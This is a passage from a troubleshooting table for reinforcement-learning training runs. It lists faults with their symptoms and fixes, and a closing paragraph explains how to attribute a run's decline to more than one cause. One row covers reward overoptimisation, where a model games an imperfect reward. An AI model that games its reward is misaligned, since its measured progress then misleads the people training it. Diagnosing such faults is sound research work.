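| Overoptimisation | Rises or stays flat | Falls | Often falls | Vary | Better reward |
| Loss of variety | Rises or stays flat | Steady or rising | Falls | Vary | Fewer updates on solved problems |
| Numerical mismatch | Falls | Falls | Usually falls | Usually fall | Matching probabilities |
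| Forgetting | Rises or stays flat | Steady or rising | Vary | Fall | Training on the lost skills |

A run can have more than one of these faults. If rerunning it with a better reward halves the decline, and then switching to an exact sampler removes the rest, both the original reward and the original sampler contributed to the decline.
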